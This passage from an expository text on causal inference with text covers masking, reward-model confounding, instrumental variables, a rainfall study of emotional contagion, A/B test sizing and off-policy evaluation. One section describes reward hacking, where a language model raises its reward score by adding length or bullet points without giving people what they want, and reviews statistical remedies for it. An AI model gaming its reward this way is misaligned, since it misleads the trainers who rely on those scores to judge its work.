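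An analyst can check for this problem before adjusting by training a classifier to predict the feature from the representation and measuring its error on new texts. Apart from sampling error, R is at most that error. The check can reveal the problem but cannot rule it out, because the bound is consistent with any amount of overlap once R exceeds α.

A smaller representation may help. Lin and colleagues studied Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs and compared their estimates with a clinical trial. Shrinking two large embeddings to 200 numbers moved both estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. This is weak evidence because every estimate was so uncertain that its own confidence interval included zero.

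### Masking the words that define the feature

Masking hides the words that define the feature before the analyst builds the representation. Deleting them turns "I loved this book!" into "I this book!", which still reveals the product but not the sentiment. Neubrander and colleagues prove that deletion preserves overlap if the remaining words give no information about the feature beyond what the confounders give. The propensity for a masked review is then an average of the propensities for the categories it might belong to. In the example, the propensities are 0.8 for books and 0.2 for films, so the average lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

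Deletion suits topic models, which ignore word order and describe a text by how much of it belongs to each topic. Large language models use word order, so the researchers instead replace each sentiment word with a placeholder. The placeholders can still reveal the feature, for example if texts with the feature contain one listed word and the others contain none. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on masked reviews, so that it cannot learn "loved" as a shortcut, but give it the original reviews when they estimate the effect. This version does not guarantee overlap, so the analyst has to check the estimated propensities.

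Another approach is to erase the feature from a finished representation. One such method, LEACE, removes everything that would let a linear model predict the feature. This removes too much, because a confounder also predicts the feature. In the example, book reviews are more likely to be positive, so erasure would also remove the product category and the estimate would return to 17 points.

Neubrander and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated documents with a true effect of 0.5. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulations, with weighting and doubly robust estimation as in the previous section.

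| Representation used for adjustment | Bias with weighting | Bias with doubly robust estimation | Texts with propensity outside 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw difference) | 0.110 | 0.110 | – |
| Topics from the full text | 0.090 | 0.020 | 99.98% |
| Topics after deletion | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |
| Topics after erasure | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.02% |

Erasure gave the best overlap but removed none of the bias, so good overlap doesn't show that an adjustment has worked. The doubly robust estimate did fairly well even with the full text. The simulated outcomes followed a simple linear formula, so the outcome model could extrapolate correctly where comparable texts were missing, but real readers' responses may be less predictable.

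A second simulation paired the text of real Amazon reviews of health products with invented outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, masking reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak, but only from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong. Gui and Veitch's method, which leaves the sentiment words visible, had a bias of 0.169 under weak confounding and 0.191 under strong confounding, with extreme propensities capped. Only about 2 per cent of its propensities were between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with at least 96 per cent for masking.

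The comparison favours masking in two ways. Its training penalised propensities outside that range, which partly explains the good overlap. The researchers also extracted the simulated confounders from masked text, so masking could not hide them. In a real log, "hated" might also be a clue to something the analyst needs to adjust for, such as a serious product defect.

Masking also requires a list of words that define the feature. The list is easy to write for "affordable" but much harder for politeness, which a writer can express through the structure of a whole sentence.

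### Correlated features in reward models

Training a reward model also involves separating the effect of one feature from the rest of the text, even though nobody specifies which feature to study. If two good qualities usually occur together, the log contains little evidence about which one readers wanted.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, a public collection of chatbot answers with scores for truthfulness and for how well each answer follows instructions. They defined the true reward as

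reward = 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction-following

and used it to decide which answer in each pair was preferred. The reward models saw only the text and the preferences. The researchers varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative one.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
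|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.7 points on the data that broke the correlation but by only 1.7 points on familiar data, so a test on familiar data would barely reveal the problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary training on that collection.

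Even with no correlation in training, scores on the two tests differed by 4.8 points. The negatively correlated pairs may simply be harder, because when one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, their total rewards tend to be closer.

Some answers are strong on one quality and weak on the other, so overlap does not fail completely, and there is no hidden factor. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the difficulty as statistical, meaning that enough data would solve it. In a linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.1 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5.3 at 0.9. But accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs had already fallen by 2.5 points at 0.3, so noisier estimates are probably not the whole explanation. The models also had to learn the two qualities from the text, and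 may have confused signs of one with signs of the other.

The researchers recommend collecting data in which someone deliberately varies the features, because changing the model's design solves only part of the problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes rewriting answers to create pairs that differ mainly in one desired quality. The rewriting can accidentally change other features, such as the use of bullet points, so the method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. This teaches the reward model that formatting has no value when the content is irrelevant, but the model could still overvalue bullet points in relevant answers.

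*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the representation into factors that should determine the reward and factors, such as length, that should not. But length may be a real cause of readers' preferences, as noted earlier.

### Using a model's internal representation

Imai and Nakamura take their text representation from the language model that produces the text, so they do not have to train a new one.

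1. Have an open language model write the texts, or repeat existing texts word for word, with random sampling switched off.
2. Save the model's internal representation of each text, which is the set of numbers from which it produces the words.
3. Train a network to compress this representation into a shorter summary, the deconfounder, and to predict the outcome from the summary separately for texts with and without the feature.
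4. Estimate the propensity from the deconfounder, then apply the doubly robust formula with sample splitting.

The internal representation determines the text, including the feature, so adjusting for it directly would destroy overlap. The third step avoids this because the network learns only to predict outcomes, separately for texts with and without the feature. The feature does not vary within either group, so information that only identifies it does not improve the predictions. Gui and Veitch's method also trains its representation to predict the feature, which makes the representation more likely to keep that information.

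In the biographies experiment, Imai and Nakamura's method estimated that military experience raised ratings by 4.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two methods based on BERT, an older language model, gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7. Every propensity they estimated was below 0.01 or above 0.99, and an effect of 45.7 points is implausible on a 100-point scale. The true effect is unknown, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the BERT methods failed than that 4.9 is right.

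The method assumes separability, meaning a writer could change the feature without changing anything else that affects the outcome. In simulations where the feature and the confounders were distinct, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. When the feature and a confounder were topics that shared words such as "college" and "senator", every method did badly.

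Whether a feature is separable from the rest of the text depends partly on how the analyst defines it. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) discusses short texts about whether the United States should support protesters in Hong Kong. A writer can add a sentence about an American commitment to Hong Kong without changing the rest. But changing a passage's ideological orientation necessarily changes its rhetoric and content, so those changes are part of the effect and the analyst should not adjust for them.

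*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for university course descriptions. It looks for influential features only in the style, because the instructor can change the style but not the subject. A rental platform could likewise treat the property as fixed and the tone of the listing's title as changeable.

Extreme propensities can show that the other features almost determine the feature of interest. It is harder to check whether changing that feature would also change the others. Imai and Nakamura suggest asking a person or a language model to alter only the feature, collecting new outcomes for the altered texts, and comparing the resulting estimate with the original one. This requires a new experiment, which an analyst with only an old log can't run.

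In practice, some information can also be lost. For Llama 3, the researchers keep only the 4,096 numbers attached to the last token (a word or part of a word), which approximate the full representation. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, also warn that an overly large network can keep information that only identifies the feature, which brings back the overlap problem. They recommend choosing the network that best predicts outcomes for new texts.

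A good ordinary embedding may work nearly as well. The same paper estimates how having a post censored on Weibo, a Chinese social network, affects a user's later posts, with the content of the original post as the confounder. Embeddings from the recent Qwen3 model gave results broadly similar to those from the internal representations. An older embedding, Sentence-BERT, reversed the sign of one effect, suggesting that having a post censored made later censorship less likely.

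### Steering one feature

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, try to change one feature while a language model is writing. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning and only a few of which are active at once. They increase one feature by varying amounts, which is called steering, and measure how strongly it appears in the text.

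Steering usually changes related features too, so randomly assigning the steered texts to readers would not isolate the chosen feature's effect. Adjusting for an embedding of each text could account for the related features, but the full embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether the chosen feature was strong or weak. This left little overlap, meaning few texts with similar embeddings but different feature strengths. To restore overlap, the researchers residualise the embedding by predicting each of its numbers from the feature and subtracting the prediction.

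Their main theorem limits the remaining bias. Suppose that the residualised embedding leaves some variation in the feature. Suppose also that, among texts with the same residualised embedding, the rest of the text differs by at most δ between the strong and weak groups, and that a difference of one unit changes the expected outcome by at most L. Then

bias ≤ 2Lδ

If L is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the estimated effect on the booking rate is wrong by at most 0.01. But neither L nor δ can be observed directly, because nobody has measured the rest of the text separately.

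Residualising can also make the same mistake as erasure. In the reviews example, suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for books and 0 for films. Its average is 0.8 among positive reviews and 0.2 among negative ones. Subtracting those averages leaves a mean of zero in both groups, and a linear regression that adjusts for the residual gives 17 points again. A more flexible model could use the exact values, but 0.2 now occurs only in positive reviews, so the number would reveal the feature and overlap would fail.

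Feldman and colleagues reduce this risk by using steered versions of the same original texts in both groups, which balances the original topics, but the side effects of steering remain. If steering a text to be more polite also makes it longer, residualising removes the average difference in length from the controls, so the estimated effect of politeness can include the effect of length.

The simulations do not test for this problem. Residualising greatly reduced bias compared with using the full embeddings, but the simulations generated outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so the average side effects that residualising removes did not affect those outcomes. The results are good evidence that full embeddings cause bias, but weaker evidence that residualised ones correct for what steering changes by accident.

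Both approaches start from experiments in which readers receive texts at random. In a log, the analyst also has to adjust for whatever influenced who wrote or saw each text. The analyst cannot use an internal representation to adjust for a hidden factor, such as a recent renovation, if nothing in the text reflects it.

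## Using instruments when the factor was not recorded

When neither the log nor the text contains any trace of the hidden factor, an analyst can still estimate the effect of a wording with an instrument, such as the randomly chosen title suggestions mentioned earlier. Aral and Nicolaides (2017), in *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, explain the method with a study by the economist Joshua Angrist of how military service affects later wages. People who expected low wages were more likely to join up, so comparing veterans with everyone else would give a biased estimate. But a draft lottery had assigned random numbers that affected each person's chance of serving. Angrist used the numbers to predict who served, then related later wages to the predictions. Because the numbers were random, the predictions were unrelated to what people had expected to earn.

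### A random writing suggestion

Suppose the rental platform never recorded prices, but one season its writing tool suggests the word "affordable" to a random half of owners. Owners can ignore the suggestion. The platform records who received it, every title and every booking rate.

| | No suggestion | Suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of titles with the word | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
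| Average booking rate | 0.3475 | 0.3425 | −0.005 |

Let Z be 1 for owners who received the suggestion and 0 for the others. The Wald estimate of the word's effect is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0]) = −0.005 / 0.20 = −0.025

Comparing titles with and without the word would still give a gap of about +0.17 in this new log, because the word is still more common among cheap listings. The Wald estimate avoids this error by comparing owners according to the suggestion they received, regardless of what they then wrote.

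1. Some owners would use the word with or without the suggestion, and others would never use it. The suggestion does not change their titles, so it does not change their bookings.
2. The remaining owners use the word only if the tool suggests it. They account for the whole fall in the average booking rate, which equals their share of all owners times the word's average effect on their listings.
3. They also account for the whole rise in the use of the word, so their share is 0.20.
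4. Dividing the fall by this share gives the average effect on their listings, −0.025.

The argument needs four conditions, and the data can fully check only one of them.

| Condition | Meaning in the example | Can the data check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The suggestion changes how often owners use the word | Yes |
| Independence | The suggestion is unrelated to price and other hidden factors | Only for recorded factors, but random assignment ensures it |
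| Exclusion | The suggestion affects bookings only through the word | No, though some tests can reveal a failure |
| Monotonicity | No owner drops the word because the tool suggested it | No, though a fall in use within some group would disprove it |

Random assignment does not ensure exclusion. If the suggestion also prompts some owners to replace an old photograph, and the new photographs raise the average booking rate by 0.005, that increase cancels the suggestion's effect through wording and the estimate is 0. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such side effect by five. An analyst can look for side effects among owners whose wording the suggestion could not change, such as those whose titles the platform had locked, because any effect on their bookings must come through something other than wording.

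Monotonicity matters because owners who do the opposite of what the tool suggests enter the calculation with a minus sign. Suppose 25 per cent of owners adopt the word because of the suggestion and 5 per cent drop it out of irritation. If the word's average effect is −0.025 for the first group and −0.05 for the second, the estimate is

(0.25 × (−0.025) − 0.05 × (−0.05)) / 0.20 = −0.019

which is smaller in size than the effect on either group.

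Even when all four conditions hold, the estimate applies only to the owners whom the suggestion persuaded. Statisticians call these owners compliers and call the average effect among them the local average treatment effect. *Challenges with Instrumental Variables* lists forgetting this restriction as a common mistake of interpretation. In the example, the suggestion raised use of the word from 0.70 to 0.90 among cheap listings and from 0.10 to 0.30 among luxury ones. Half of the compliers therefore had luxury listings, which is why the estimate of −0.025 matches the average effect across all listings. If the tool had instead persuaded 30 per cent of cheap owners and 10 per cent of luxury owners, use would still have risen by 0.20, but the estimate would have been −0.0125. An analyst without prices could not distinguish these two cases.

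The method also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 listings and as much random variation as before, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.32 to +0.27. Even a precise estimate would apply to only one text feature. The trainer could use it to correct the score of every title containing "affordable", but the scores of all other wordings would remain confounded.

### Rainfall and the mood of Facebook posts

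Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain as an instrument in a large-scale study of whether cheerful or gloomy Facebook posts lead friends to write similar ones. A simple correlation cannot answer this, because friends tend to resemble each other, experience the same events and influence each other in both directions. The researchers reasoned that rain changes what people write but is not affected by their moods.

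The study covered English-speaking users in the 100 largest US cities on 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012. Software classified each post by whether it contained positive words, negative words or both. The researchers then averaged the results by city and day and fitted the model

mood in city = day effect + city effect + β × local rain + γ × friends' mood + noise

Here γ (gamma) measures contagion, and rain in the friends' cities is the instrument for the friends' mood. Rain often falls on neighbouring cities at the same time, so the main analysis used only days when the users' own city was dry.

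Rain changed the wording only slightly. An average rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.60) and increased negative posts by 1.16 per cent (0.78 to 1.55). The estimated contagion was much larger than these effects of rain. *Weather impacts expressed sentiment* (2017) later examined the same link between weather and wording in 3.5 billion Facebook and Twitter posts, so relevance is the best supported of the conditions.

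| One additional post | Change in friends' positive posts | Change in friends' negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1.75 | −1.80 |
| Negative | −1.26 | +1.29 |

By these estimates, a rainy day in New York City produces about 1,500 more negative posts there and about 700 more by friends elsewhere. The results were similar on days when the users' own city was wet, and barely changed when the researchers controlled for how often people wrote about the weather. In a placebo test, friends' future weather had no significant effect on today's posts.

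We cannot tell from the rainfall data whether gloomy posts lower people's mood or whether people miss the cheerful ones, because rain makes friends' posts less positive and more negative at the same time. Each model attributes the whole response to one of these changes. The figures in the table fit this explanation. 1.26 is 72 per cent of 1.75, and 1.29 is 72 per cent of 1.80, as they would be if the two figures in each pair were the same response divided by different changes in friends' posts.

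A more serious objection is that rain in a friend's city can affect a user in many ways besides the mood of the friend's posts, which would violate the exclusion restriction. In *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a blog post on weather as an instrument, Gaurav Sood points out that more people are likely to be at home in bad weather. Friends at home may send more private messages, comment more or cancel a visit, and the controls for weather-related posts would not capture these effects.

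Aral and Nicolaides provide evidence of one alternative route, using weather as an instrument for running in data on about 1.1 million people who shared their runs on a fitness network. An extra kilometre run by friends led a person to run an extra 0.3 kilometres the same day. If rain in one city reduces running in another, and running improves mood, then the rain could lower mood in the second city without anyone there reading a post. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather, each a possible violation of exclusion. Many of the violations were large enough to overturn published results.

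Even a small violation matters here because the instrument changes the wording so little. If rain reduced positive posts by friends elsewhere by 0.6 per cent through some other route, that would add about 0.5 to the contagion estimate of 1.75. Independence is also less certain than it first appears. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows that when rainfall and trends in the outcome are similar in nearby places, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99 per cent of simulations. The placebo test with future weather partly protects against this problem, but it does not protect against friends staying at home.

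### The randomised counterpart

Facebook also ran a randomised experiment on the same question, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock report in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Kramer, who worked at Facebook, was also a researcher on the rainfall study.

For one week in January 2012, the company filtered the news feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts chosen at random.

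| Posts reduced in the feed | Change in positive words written | Change in negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The changes are in percentage points of all the words a person wrote. They go in the same directions as in the rainfall study, which supports the conclusion that mood spreads through text. The experiment also varied positive and negative posts separately, and each had its own effect. The cause is still somewhat uncertain, because hiding cheerful posts also hides their subjects, such as weddings and holidays.

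The two studies give different estimates of the size of the effect. The rainfall model divides each friend's influence by the person's number of friends, so γ also describes how a person responds when all their friends change together. About 47 per cent of posts contained positive words. Removing half of those from a feed would lower the share to about 31 per cent, and with a γ of 1.75, the positive share of the reader's own posts would then fall by about 28 points. In the experiment, positive words fell by only about 2 per cent of their usual level, which corresponds to roughly one point. The comparison is rough, because the filter applied to one viewing at a time and the hidden posts remained visible on friends' own pages. But a γ above 1 is implausible anyway, because a shared change in mood would then grow each time it passed between friends. The difference suggests that much of the rainfall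 estimate reflects other routes or errors in the model.

Concerns about consent in the experiment also give researchers a reason to look for instruments. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma wrote for the journal that Facebook's data collection may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. In *Words on the Web*, Coviello, Fowler and Franceschetti (2014) then presented the rainfall method as a way to avoid experiments on users' emotions, and extended it to other categories of words.

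### Candidate instruments in text logs

A platform can create a much better instrument than rain by randomising encouragement, as with the writing suggestion. In *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs*, Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016) did this on Facebook by randomly encouraging some users' friends to give feedback, to measure how receiving it affected those users. Ordinary observational estimates were too high for some effects and too low for others, so an analyst could not have corrected them by assuming that confounding always exaggerates effects.

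An encouragement used as an instrument can still violate the exclusion restriction. *Methods to identify linear network models* notes that a policy aimed at a person's neighbours may affect that person even if the neighbours do not change their behaviour. On a rental platform, an owner who ignores a suggestion might still mention it to other owners.

An analyst with an old log has to look for variation that the organisation created for other reasons.

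| Candidate | Why the wording changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of a writer or support agent | People have different writing habits | A polite agent may also solve problems faster, and managers may send difficult customers to experienced staff |
| Change of template | Everyone's text changes on a known date | Demand, prices or the page layout may change around the same date |
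| Change of model version | The new model writes differently for all users | Accuracy, length and tone change together |
| Past A/B tests | Chance decided who saw each version of a product | The tested change may affect outcomes directly and wording only slightly |

Support agents can also violate monotonicity. One agent may apologise more often than a colleague to angry customers but less often to calm ones, so switching between them adds apologies to some conversations and removes them from others.

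Changes of model version look attractive because they affect many conversations at once and have nothing to do with any one customer. But suppose a new version increases the share of polite replies by 0.20 and the share of long replies by 0.30, and satisfaction rises by 0.03. If b1 is the effect of politeness and b2 the effect of length, the log shows only that

0.20 × b1 + 0.30 × b2 = 0.03

Politeness could have an effect of 0.15 and length no effect, or length could have an effect of 0.10 and politeness no effect, and many other combinations fit the data equally well. Separating the two effects requires at least one more instrument that changes politeness and length in different proportions, such as a second model version that is equally polite but briefer. Real versions differ in hundreds of ways, including how often they are right, so a few version changes cannot separate all the effects.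 A version change can still show whether the new version does better overall, provided the company assigned versions at random or nothing else changed at the same time.

Past A/B tests are more promising because their assignment was random. If a test randomly assigned titles, the analyst can use its results directly, without an instrument. A test of a different feature, such as a lower character limit for titles, could serve as an instrument for title length if the limit did not change the page in other ways. Mummalaneni et al. (2026) combined a large field experiment on Twitter with a doubly robust instrumental-variable method to study how people who post respond to likes and retweets.

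### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes the text. The Wald estimate then divides by a number close to zero, which makes it unstable and magnifies any violation of exclusion. Confounding can also bias the estimate again, even if the instrument was assigned at random.

Suppose owners ignore the writing suggestion completely. By chance, the group that receives it will have slightly more or fewer cheap listings than the other group. Both the use of "affordable" and the booking rate will be a little higher in whichever group has more of them. Dividing the difference in booking rate by the difference in the use of "affordable" then tends to give a positive number, much like the raw gap of 0.17. These chance differences in price matter much less when the suggestion has a large effect on wording.

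Analysts measure an instrument's strength with the first-stage F-statistic. For a single instrument, F is the square of the change in the text feature divided by its standard error. The suggestion that raised the word's use by 0.20 has an F of about 42 with 1,000 listings, while one that raised it by 0.02 would have an F of about 0.4. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 10. When an analyst combines many instruments, a rough approximation is

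remaining bias ≈ bias of the raw comparison / F

The raw gap of 0.17 differs from the true effect of −0.025 by 0.195. With an F of 5, about a fifth of that bias remains, or about 0.039, so the estimate would be around +0.014, which has the wrong sign.

A high F is not reassuring if the analyst searched for it. Sood warns that researchers can measure rain by its amount, its duration or the area it covers, and will probably choose the measure with the largest F. An analyst who searches hundreds of past A/B tests for ones that changed the use of "affordable" faces the same problem. Some tests will appear relevant only because chance put more cheap listings in one group, so selecting them favors tests that are confounded. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the tests on one part of the log and estimating the effect on another.

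### An instrument for the confounder

Loghmani's DeconfoundLM instead uses an instrument to estimate the effect of the recorded confounder, and then subtracts that effect. The instrument therefore has to change the confounder, whereas the writing suggestion changed the text.

| | Instrument for the text | Instrument for the confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Random suggestion to write "affordable" | Random discount on the nightly price |
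| Effect it estimates | The word on bookings | The price on bookings |
| Must the log contain the price? | No | Yes |
| Likely violation | Owners also improve their photographs | Owners also add "affordable" to the title |

In the second case, the log must contain the price because the method subtracts a different amount from each listing's outcome. DeconfoundLM therefore does not correct for unrecorded factors. For example, an unrecorded renovation that influences both the title and the bookings would still bias the result, even if the analyst estimated the price effect precisely.

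Starting the discount after the owner has finalized the title can avoid the likely violation in the last row. Guests would then see the same title at different prices, and the difference in bookings would reflect the price alone.

### Proposals to use instruments against reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a language model raises its score without giving people what they want, for example by adding length or bullet points. Most of the causal remedies that *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reviews make the reward insensitive to such features, adjust for them or separate them from the rest of the text. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes an instrument. With D for the response, Y for the true preference and Z for the instrument, the estimate is

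Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. For a Z that takes only two values, this is the Wald estimate.

Fokoué suggests using randomly assigned response templates that constrain the format independently of the content. The assignment would be random, but the other conditions for an instrument are hard to satisfy. The template (Z) must change the quality of the response (D) and affect preferences only through that quality. A template that fixes only the format can affect preferences without changing the content. If quality means content, then Cov(Z, D) is close to zero and the instrument is irrelevant. If quality includes format, the template is relevant, but the estimate measures the effect of the format features that Fokoué wants to remove.

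A better instrument for content might be random access to a correct reference document while the model writes its answer, with an editor then putting every answer into the same format and length. Even then, the document could make the answers both more accurate and more confident, and one instrument could not separate those two effects. The log also contains only ratings, not true preferences. If raters reward confidence for its own sake, the estimate will include that reward, because confidence is then a real cause of the rating.

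Assigning templates at random would still help a trainer find out how much bullet points or headings alone raise ratings. The format is then the text feature being studied, and it is itself randomized, so the trainer can simply compare average ratings between templates.

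## Randomising which text is shown

In a randomised experiment, chance decides the text itself, rather than a suggestion that owners can ignore. If a coin toss determines whether a title contains "affordable", cheap and luxury listings are equally likely to get the word, and so are renovated and unrenovated ones. The baseline difference, which was 0.212 in the log, becomes zero on average. The same balance holds for every factor that preceded the coin toss, including those nobody recorded or thought of.

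Any single experiment will still have some imbalance. With 500 listings in each group, the shares of cheap listings will typically differ by about 3 percentage points, which changes the difference in booking rates by about 0.01. This random error shrinks as the experiment grows.

### Choosing the design

The experimenter first decides what chance will vary.

| What chance decides | Example | What the comparison measures |
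|---|---|---|
| The whole text | Two headlines for one story | All the differences between the two texts together |
| One feature | The same title with or without "affordable" | The effect of that feature |
| The model | Meta's test of AdLlama | The effect of giving people that model, however they use it |
| The prompt | An instruction to write briefly or in detail | The effect of the instruction through the texts it produces |

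Varying one feature gives the clearest answer, but only about that feature. Whole texts are easier to collect because writers already produce alternatives. When a test compares models, the result also depends on how people use what the models write. For example, the rise in click rates with AdLlama includes the effect of what advertisers did with its suggestions. Changing the prompt is an easy way to vary a model's style. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* that changing only the prompt leaves the model's safety training intact and works even when a company can use the model only through an online interface.

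An experiment can randomly assign texts to listings or to viewers. Assigning them to viewers lets the same property appear under both titles, so differences between properties cancel out. Many websites assign browser cookies instead of people, and *Imperfect Treatment Assignments* (Coey, 2016) identifies this as a source of problems. A guest who searches on a phone and books on a laptop may see both titles, which makes the groups more alike and usually makes the effect look smaller.

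Tests of text should normally run for whole weeks, because weekday and weekend readers differ. The experimenter should also fix the end date in advance. An experimenter who checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as they are statistically significant has about a 14 per cent chance of finding an effect that does not exist, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

Splitting people equally between two texts gives the most precise comparison. Showing a new text to only 10 per cent of people limits the harm if it is bad, but the experiment needs about 2.8 times as many people in total for the same precision.

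### How many listings a test needs

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the rule of thumb in Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, becomes

n per group = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual rate of the outcome and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from two conventions, a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect.

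1. The difference between the two groups' rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n).
2. A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. For an 80 per cent chance of such a result, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all.
4. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7 p(1 − p)/d², which rounds up to 16.

| Test | p | d | Number per group |
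|---|---|---|---|
| "Affordable" in all kinds of listing | 0.35 | 0.025 | About 5,800 |
| "Affordable" in luxury listings only | 0.20 | 0.05 | About 1,000 |
| The suggestion tool, in all kinds of listing | 0.35 | 0.005 | About 146,000 |

The suggestion tool needs 25 times as many listings as direct assignment because only a fifth of owners change their wording. This makes the difference in bookings a fifth as large, and the number of listings needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. The Wald calculation does not reduce this number, since it multiplies the estimate and its error by the same amount. These figures treat each listing as a single yes-or-no outcome, which is the noisiest case. Fewer listings may be enough if each contributes its booking rate over many nights.

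Effects on real websites are often much smaller. Kohavi and colleagues, several of whom have run large testing programmes, put typical improvements below 1 per cent of the existing rate. Detecting a 2 per cent relative improvement on a click rate of 7.19 per cent takes about 516,000 users per group.

They also re-examined a marketing study of 919 visits in which rounded web elements appeared to raise clicks by 55 per cent over square ones. Their three replications, each with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users, found increases of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none statistically significant. With 919 visits, only a measured increase of roughly 50 per cent or more could have been significant, so a small true effect could reach significance only if the test greatly exaggerated it. A reward model trained only on the "significant" winners of small tests would learn such exaggerations.

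Randomising several features with a separate coin toss for each can reduce the number of listings needed, because the same listings then test all the features at once. This works well unless the effect of one feature depends strongly on another.

### Reusing a log with known probabilities

A platform can avoid running a separate experiment for every question by having its system choose at random among a few acceptable texts each time and record the probability of the choice. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that does this, storing the circumstances, choice, probability and outcome of every decision. The simplest scheme picks uniformly among the options with some small probability and otherwise makes the usual choice. On the MSN homepage, where the system picked at random 33 per cent of the time, it raised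 click rates in one segment by more than 25 per cent over the editors' ordering in a two-week test.

An analyst can use such a log to estimate how well a different policy, meaning a different rule for choosing texts, would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation. With a_i for the text shown on occasion i, x_i for the circumstances and r_i for the outcome, the estimate is

value of new policy ≈ (1/N) × sum over i of [new probability of a_i given x_i / logged probability of a_i given x_i] × r_i

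Suppose the system shows each of 1,000 visitors title A with probability 0.8 or title B with probability 0.2. A gets 80 clicks from 800 views and B gets 30 from 200. The analyst can use these logs to estimate the click rate of other policies without running them. For a policy that always shows B, each click on B gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each click on A gets a weight of 0, so the estimate is 30 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.15. For a policy that shows each title half the time, the weights are 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and the estimate is (80 × 0.625 + 30 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.125.

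The price of this flexibility is variance. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a formula that, for one kind of visitor, reduces to

variance = (1/N) × [sum over a of (new probability of a)² × μ(a) / logged probability of a − V²]

Here μ(a) is the click rate of text a, and V is the value of the new policy. For the policy that always shows B, μ(B) and V are both 0.15.

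| Logged probability of B | Standard error with 1,000 visitors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.122 |

The standard error is nearly as large as the click rate when the probability of showing B is 0.01. If that probability is zero, the log contains no evidence about B, which is the overlap problem again.

These are inverse-propensity weights with exactly known propensities, so the log can omit the factors that guided the system's choices. Suppose software had randomly drawn the titles in the original log, using "affordable" with probability 0.8 for cheap properties and 0.1 for luxury ones. Weighting by those stored probabilities would give the correct effect of −0.025 even if the log omitted prices.

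One such log can also evaluate many policies. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so evaluating a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 A/B tests. This assumes that every option had a reasonable chance of appearing, which requires much more data when there are many options. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations concentrated on the ten most promising items evaluated a good policy as accurately as 100,000 uniformly random ones. But the concentrated log could not evaluate a policy that used any of the other 9,990 items.

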